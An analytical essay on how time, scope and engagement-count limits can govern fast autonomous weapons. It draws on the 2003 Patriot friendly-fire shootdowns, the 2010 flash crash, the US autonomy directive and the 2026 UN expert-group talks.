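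Even in the model's larger area, a harmless object appears only about once every three minutes, so a faulty weapon would probably rarely find twelve to shoot at in one minute. A high rate of fire is most dangerous when many harmless objects appear close together, as when a squadron flies home.

A stopping time of 60 seconds may also be optimistic, because people have to understand a fault before they can correct it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Several automatic safety systems responded within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that a closed valve was blocking the emergency cooling, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve that had stuck open. A weapon firing every five seconds could carry out 96 engagements in eight minutes.

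Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon engages, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. An intercontinental bomber and a quadcopter armed with a pistol could both be fully autonomous, but the bomber has far greater damage potential.

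To compare the effects of one fault, Scharre imagines four radar-hunting weapons whose seekers all mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- A HARM missile has little time or space in which to find a wrong target, and its crew can decline to fire another.
- A Harpy has far more of both. Its users may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one object.
- A reusable drone that asks a human to approve each target can search as widely as a Harpy, but the human can stop the attacks after the first mistake.
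- The same drone without human approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and range over thousands of miles.

Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it can't come back, but a government might send a reusable drone to watch a tense border. If the drone destroyed an enemy radar there, it might start a war even though it had identified its target correctly.

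### Where the model breaks down

The model treats each encounter as a separate chance of error, but errors often occur together. Suppose a weapon works perfectly on 99 days out of 100, and on the hundredth an unusual condition makes it treat every harmless object as a target. With 480 such objects a day, the daily average is still 4.8 wrongful engagements, but most days have none and the bad day could have hundreds. A 50-day trial would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing the problem.

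Scharre worries that identical weapons share their flaws, so a whole fleet could fail at once. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Machines can therefore make fewer mistakes than people on average, but their worst failures can be much worse.

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. The ICRC cites hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. A weapon that errs 1 per cent of the time on a test range may therefore err more often in war. Its error rate may also rise during a long grant of authority, as the enemy learns what fools it.

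#### A commander's forecast

The model's steady rate of arrivals is also unrealistic, because a stretch of sea may be empty at midnight and full of fishing boats at dawn. This variation matters legally because the user has to judge every possible strike in advance.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins at activation, even if the weapon fires hours later, because no human takes part after activation. On this view, the user's forecast must cover the whole area and period, including reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues describe the legal standard as "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects.

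A commander's forecast becomes less reliable as it covers a larger area and a longer time. Suppose a commander judges that a village is empty, and there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that people will return. The judgement has a 99 per cent chance of holding for half an hour and a 62 per cent chance for a day. If the area contains ten such villages and people return to each independently, the chance that all ten judgements hold is about 90 per cent for half an hour and less than 1 per cent for a day.

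In practice, the same battle might drive people into several villages at once, and a commander may know that refugees are on the road. The rate of change also varies widely from place to place. If an empty patch of ocean had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing each hour, a forecast would have a 98 per cent chance of still holding after 24 hours. No single time limit suits every setting, and a commander who wants a longer grant of authority can sometimes get one safely by choosing a place where little changes.

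### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where traffic is heavier and harder to identify. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the automatic logic was unsuitable for use against aircraft. In the model's terms, the Army had moved that logic to a setting with more harmless arrivals and a higher chance of error for each.

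#### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft a coded identification request and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

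Scharre says the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human approved the shot. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The British inquiry found several other contributory factors. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from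 the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a milder conclusion from the American investigators, who found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is consistent with the British finding that the rules themselves were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

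The broad target profile and the habit of firing early each increased the risk from the other. A narrower profile might have kept the Tornado from ever appearing as a missile, and even with the broad profile, the aircraft would probably have stopped appearing as one after a longer wait.

#### The American F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before any launch, but they left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available one fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile probably homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.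 The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The official summary describes the decision differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working. This may be why the accounts still differ on whether anyone meant to fire.

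If the summary is right, people's errors are not always as independent as Scharre hopes. Three groups of operators looked at similar displays, talked to one another and reached the same wrong answer.

The crew at the front had only seconds. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, writes that they could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of an aircraft or a missile, but their own missiles launched before anyone could check. Another battery, about 100 miles to the rear, also identified a second F/A-18 as an enemy missile. Its officers had more time, and they held their fire to examine the data despite orders to launch. This part of the account depends on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

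#### Very small error rates and very many aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of about 60 Patriot units. Patriots could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error could produce a shootdown. If there were two million observations, two shootdowns would amount to one error per million. But Patriot seldom fired, and Hawley (2007) calculated in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that those two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements. The one-in-a-million rate is useful for estimating how many shootdowns future air traffic would produce, but the 18 per cent is a better guide to how far a crew should trust the system when it recommends a shot.

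The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. It recommended more operator control. An Army inquiry quoted by Hawley said the system was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. After the second shootdown of a friendly aircraft, the Air Force required its own permission for every Patriot launch. Hawley says there is often too little time to ask for permission against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came.

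Friendly fire remains too common for automation to be the only cause. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024 and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the military's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting". A fair comparison of human and automatic firing would need to count how many friendly aircraft each had the chance to shoot at.

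### When fast systems react to each other

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in this "flash crash", which Defense One (2015) uses as a warning about autonomous weapons that interact at high speed.

A fund set a computer program to sell a large number of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the stock market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. If the volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program would go from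 selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new investors had arrived to buy them.

For another minute and a half, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, so the fall ended without anyone having to correct it.

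The crash supports the claim that several weapon systems can each follow their instructions and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Testing one side's weapons alone would not reveal the problem, and the enemy won't share its software for a joint test. Scharre adds that everyone running a nuclear power station wants it to work safely, while an enemy in war tries to make things go wrong.

Fast weapons can set off a cycle of shots only if one side's fire triggers the other's. Two warships whose guns fire only at incoming missiles cannot start such a cycle, because neither gun launches anything that the other would shoot at. If each ship may also strike the source of an attack automatically, one false track could begin an exchange. If each side fires back ten seconds after the other's shot and a human needs a minute to intervene, the ships will have fired about six shots by then. Fast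 reactions are much more dangerous in this case because the ships may also fire at a wider range of targets.

Weapons also take time to reach their targets, and they run out of ammunition, whereas trading programs can sell the same contract over and over. A fast exchange of cyber attacks would resemble the crash more closely than an exchange of missiles would. Weapons can also do permanent damage, such as sinking a ship and killing its crew, whereas share prices recovered the same afternoon.

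The analogy fails most seriously over who can call a halt. All the traders in the futures contract used the same exchange, which could stop them all at once. After the crash, the SEC, the American stock market regulator, worked with exchanges to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far. Even a body with the power to halt trading may get the timing wrong. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event.

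Foreign Policy (2018) warns that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, and that a "flash war" would be disastrous. A government can pause its own weapons, but this leaves it undefended if the enemy keeps firing. It can reduce that danger by pausing only its strikes on enemy launchers while its guns keep shooting down missiles.

A person can sometimes slow or stop escalation. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre recounts that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov had time to think, and the warning system had no authority to launch anything in response.

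The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that the risk of friendly fire at machine speed encourages armed forces to keep humans in the decision as a fail-safe. Where a human would be too slow, a limit on the number of engagements could stop a runaway weapon, and a force could adopt that limit without the enemy's agreement.

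## How do rules and procedures permit speed while limiting duration and scope?

A cap on the number of engagements lets a gun fire at full speed but still stops it if something goes wrong. Similar limits appear in American policy, the drafts of a UN expert group and the orders that air defence crews follow. They restrict when, where or at what a weapon may fire, but mostly not how quickly it reacts.

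### The American directive

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, which took effect in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. A captain can exercise judgement by deciding in advance when, where and at what a gun may fire. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021, under the previous version of the directive, that a human had to authorise the engagement, and calls the colonel "simply wrong".

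The directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a "timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Scharre (2023) notes that the limit on area was new, since the 2012 version mentioned only time, and that the wording had softened from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

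The directive sets no maximum time or area. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for a month complies with this rule if its commander intended that. The rule requires a weapon to stay within the authority it was granted, but does not require that authority to be brief. It also sets no minimum delay before the weapon fires.

#### The exemption for fast attacks

Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts certain weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" from this review. To qualify, a weapon must have human supervision, target only materiel, and defend either a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

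The exemption allows a high tempo only if the scope stays narrow. A gun that shoots down rockets over a base qualifies, but the same gun sent to hunt for rocket launchers does not, however quickly the launchers move. Regional commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside these conditions without first getting approval.

Some of the conditions are less strict than they appear. The Pentagon's dictionary counts ships and aircraft as materiel, so an exempt weapon may fire at a crewed aircraft even though it may not target people as such. Patriot, which appears to fit the exemption, killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The defence may also be "networked", with the weapon some distance from the base it protects, and the directive sets no maximum distance. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, even against attacks that are neither fast nor large.

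The exemption does not limit duration either. It requires the supervisor to be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the decision window is four seconds, the supervisor probably cannot prevent a wrong first shot but may prevent the second. One wrong shot might be acceptable if it hits a decoy, but not if it hits an airliner.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Adding small boats to a gun's targets could require one, but letting the gun run for 12 hours instead of 20 minutes would not, unless officials decided that this was a new mission.

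Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are also exempt. The operator can select a group, but it must be a particular one, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class or model of aircraft. An officer can therefore approve shots at eight missiles visible on a screen in one decision, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous in American terms.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the basic requirement that a weapon stay within its intended time and area. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, so it would not restrain an automatic counterstrike on an enemy's computers.

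The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive in 2026, although Emil Michael told senators in May that it needed updating. In July, Tan was still arguing that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary issued a memo in November meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Faster approval would get the weapons to troops sooner, which is separate from how soon the weapons may fire.

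### The UN expert group's limits

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also has a protocol limiting how long some landmines can stay active. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would become law. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

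A detailed list of limits appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December. It says that states should make sure the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft has three other measures that bear on a grant of authority:

- A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, for example by learning during the mission.
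- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself.
- It should operate only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

These measures limit persistence and most aspects of scope. The rule on mission parameters, for example, would stop a machine from expanding its task from "stop objects entering this sector" to "defeat the attack". None of the measures limits tempo. Even the cap on engagements restricts their total number, not their rate, so a gun allowed twelve engagements could carry them all out in a minute or spread them over a night.

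The idea predates 2025. In a 2023 report, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope.

#### What the group adopted

The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, although it stopped the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of the 5th. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the agreed description, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" lethally and without an operator intervening.

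According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A gun with an automatic mode could therefore count even if its crew never uses that mode. The chair also distinguished, as the American directive does, between a group of targets that people have selected and a class of targets within which the machine chooses.

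EJIL: Talk! criticises the description for covering any components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required them to be functionally integrated. In a modern network, one radar may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so it may be impossible to know beforehand which combination will be the weapon. This also affects limits on area. A gun with a 4 km range keeps that range when another ship's radar feeds it data, but a network free to pick any launcher in the fleet has the reach of the whole fleet. A grant of authority to a network therefore has to name the launchers it covers.

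The final report requires human control and judgement and sets out measures for exercising them, including one on mission parameters in paragraph 36(d). Türkiye put on record its understanding that this paragraph allows autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection. On that reading, a gun may react at any speed within limits that a person has set.

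In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text before adoption. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration, area and number of engagements among the cuts, but it does not confirm that they survived. The December wording is therefore only weak evidence of what states agreed, though it is good evidence of what they were discussing.

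A commander sets a 30-minute limit because the weapon's behaviour over that period seems foreseeable. If the weapon itself is unpredictable, even 30 minutes may be too long.

#### What the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, supported the draft then under discussion as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents a person, and the other would restrict the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The chair's draft included a restriction to military objects in December but no longer did by July.

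The ICRC worries that weapons aimed at people could harm wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons once they existed. Neither concern would require slowing down a gun that fires only at missiles, because a missile is military by nature and carries no people.

### The Review Conference in November

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

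Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about 2 a.m., the text on the screen still provided for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 both were gone.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records the position Russia had set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia accepted that humans should control these weapons but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The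 ICRC said it regretted the outcome, while the Swiss president of the conference defended it as a "significant step forward".

Support for a treaty seems to have grown, although the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries said in a joint statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November, but its figure includes states that were only open to a binding instrument.

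Governments in Geneva argued mainly about whether limits should be law, and much less about whether a weapon may react at machine speed. The United States opposes a treaty mandate, yet its own directive requires weapons to be designed to keep to an intended time and area. Governments that prefer national rules can argue that such rules are quicker to adapt to a new threat, and that a foreign inspector can't easily check a time limit that exists only in software. But a government that writes its own rule can also waive or rewrite it in a crisis, when the limit matters most. A treaty would not prevent violations, but it would give officers and allies a firmer rule to appeal to.

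### Free, tight and hold

Air defence crews have long worked under standing orders that limit what they may shoot at but do not slow them down. American forces use three weapons control orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

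Suppose eight objects appear on a screen. The crew identifies five as hostile and one as friendly, but cannot identify the other two. The crew may fire at seven under weapons free, at five under weapons tight, and at none under weapons hold unless one of them attacks. Once a machine had finished identifying the objects, it could obey any of these orders equally fast.

Commanders can set different orders for different kinds of target or different blocks of airspace. A battery might be "weapons free" for ballistic missiles and "weapons tight" for aircraft. This gives commanders fine control over scope, but the orders usually last until someone changes them, so they do little to limit persistence.

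Weapons control orders also depend on the rules for identification. In 2003 Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. If a crew treats such a label as positive identification, weapons tight offers no more protection than weapons free. For the order to restrict fire, a commander has to specify what evidence is enough, and collecting that evidence may take longer than a fast attack allows.

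Crews can set limits within an automatic mode. On Aegis warships, for example, they can program rules that allow automatic fire only at tracks that meet set conditions, such as a certain range, bearing, altitude and speed. A limit on bearing, which confines fire to a sector, does not delay firing, because the computer checks a bearing far faster than a launcher can turn. It can also keep a gun from firing towards a harbour or a neighbouring ship. Its weakness is that the enemy may attack from outside the sector.

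### One grant from activation to expiry

These pieces fit together in a single order. Suppose the warship's captain expects fast missiles from the north tonight and writes the following grant. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

- **Tempo:** no hold before a shot and no limit on the rate of fire.
- **Persistence:** 30 minutes. An officer at the console may renew it from the 20th minute.
- **Scope:** objects below 300 metres that approach the ship at more than 280 metres a second, within a 60-degree sector and 4 km. The gun may not ask other ships to fire.
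- **Number of engagements:** at most twelve per grant.
- **On expiry:** the gun stays ready but needs approval for each shot.

| Time | What happens | What the gun may do next |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The officer checks that no friendly aircraft are due from the north and activates the gun | Fire without approval until 22:30, up to 12 engagements |
| 22:09 | A friendly helicopter crosses the sector at 60 metres a second | The same, because the helicopter does not fit the profile |
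| 22:14 | Two missiles arrive ten seconds apart at 1,000 metres a second, and the gun destroys both | Ten more engagements |
| 22:22 | The officer reviews both engagements and renews the grant | Fire without approval until 22:52, up to 12 engagements |
| 22:41 | The officer learns that friendly fighters will return from the north, low and fast, at 23:00 | The same, but the officer decides not to renew |
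| 22:52 | The grant expires | Fire only with approval for each shot |

The officer makes three decisions in 52 minutes, none of them in the seconds when a missile is approaching. The gun reacts to the missiles as fast as it would under a grant of authority that lasted a year. The fighters, which might well have fitted the target profile, are safer because the grant has expired by the time they arrive.

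The cap matters if the gun develops a fault. A faulty gun firing once every five seconds would use up its twelve engagements in just under a minute. Without a cap, it could carry out 360 in half an hour. If the officer needed eight minutes to understand the fault, as at Three Mile Island, the cap would prevent 84 of the 96 engagements possible in that time. If the officer could stop the gun within a minute, the cap would make no difference.

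A cap is harder to choose for a launcher that can engage many missiles at once. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of a hit and the launcher may fire a second one after a miss. A raid of eight missiles then takes 9.6 interceptors on average, with only about a 1 per cent chance of taking more than twelve. But if 20 missiles arrive together, a launcher capped at twelve interceptors cannot fire at eight or more of them, and the officer may not have time to raise the cap. The captain has to set the cap high enough for the largest raid that seems likely, and so accept more damage if the launcher goes wrong.

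### When the grant runs out during an attack

Suppose the captain had no reason to let the grant lapse and the officer forgot to renew it. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second comes into view 30 km away, ten seconds before expiry. When the grant runs out, the missile is 20 km from the ship, and the gun can't reach it for another 16 seconds. An officer who notices at once and needs ten seconds might still approve the shot in time. With eight missiles, the officer would have to approve the shots as a group.

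One remedy, as with the longer battles considered earlier, is to let the authority run until ten minutes after the last engagement. But a faulty gun that fires at empty sky would extend its own authority with every burst, and an enemy could keep a working gun authorized by sending a decoy every nine minutes. The authority therefore also needs a fixed maximum duration.

A narrower extension avoids most of the problem. When the gun's authority expires, it could continue for two more minutes, but only against objects that the radar was already tracking and that fit the profile. Two minutes is enough because a missile at 300 metres a second takes about 87 seconds to fly from the horizon to within 4 km. The gun would need a renewal or a separate approval to fire at anything that appears later. If more waves follow, the officer can renew the authority while the gun engages the first.

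The American directive seems to let a commander include the two minutes in a weapon's time limit from the start. The weapon must stop or ask whether to continue when it reaches the limit, but the commander's intent determines what that limit is.

### Forged renewals

An enemy might want to forge a renewal so that the gun is still firing when the fighters return, or a cancellation just before attacking. Neither is easy on a crewed ship if the officer has to turn a key at the console, because there is no radio message to imitate. A weapon that receives renewals by radio is more vulnerable to such forgeries.

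Such a weapon must be able to verify who sent each message, and each message needs a number that works only once. Otherwise an enemy could record the genuine renewal at 22:22 and replay it half an hour later. The weapon also needs its own clock. If it takes the time from satellite signals, an enemy who can fake those signals might keep the time it receives from ever reaching 22:52. The American directive requires cybersecurity and tamper protection in proportion to the harm interference could cause.

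Designers can also limit what a successful forgery achieves. A radio message might extend the weapon's operation by 30 minutes but not add targets or widen its sector, and after four hours the weapon might require renewal through a second, separate channel. An enemy who had broken only the first channel could then keep the weapon active for a few hours at most, against the same narrow range of targets.

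Stricter checks will sometimes reject a genuine officer. If an officer renews every 20 minutes and the system wrongly refuses one message in a hundred, it will refuse about five valid renewals a week. The ten minutes left on each grant give the officer time to try again. Without that margin, each wrong refusal could disarm the ship.

### Emergency settings that become routine

The grant is more likely to fail from habitual renewal than from a fault or a clever enemy. An attack could come on any night, so every renewal looks reasonable on its own. At one renewal every 20 minutes, officers would press the button 2,160 times in a 30-day month. They would probably stop thinking about each renewal well before the month ended, and the half-hour grant would then be permanent in practice.

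In 2003, Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode in airspace that had thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The American authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence, granted in 1956, was still in force in 1968.

One safeguard is to make renewal harder as time passes. The officer on watch could renew for the first day, the captain for the first week, and a commander ashore after that, each giving a written reason that refers to a current threat. Higher approval adds little burden because it is rarely needed. But a commander ashore knows less about the local traffic than the officer does, so the commander's approval should add to the officer's checks rather than replace them.

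If the ship's log records 2,160 renewals in a month and no refusals or narrowed grants, either nothing relevant happened or the officers weren't checking. To find out which, the staff could run an exercise in which they announce a friendly flight through the sector and see whether the officer on duty lets the grant lapse.

Scope can drift in the same way. Suppose a slow drone gets through one night and the captain lowers the gun's minimum target speed from 280 to 50 metres a second. Once the drones have gone, nobody has a pressing reason to change it back, even though light aircraft may now fit the profile. Each renewal could restore the original profile by default, so an officer who wants the broader one has to choose it again.

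The waiver in the American directive has the same weakness, because it has no end date. The Pentagon could let each waiver lapse after a year unless the deputy secretary signed it again. That would not delay an urgently needed weapon, since the first signature would still be enough to field it.
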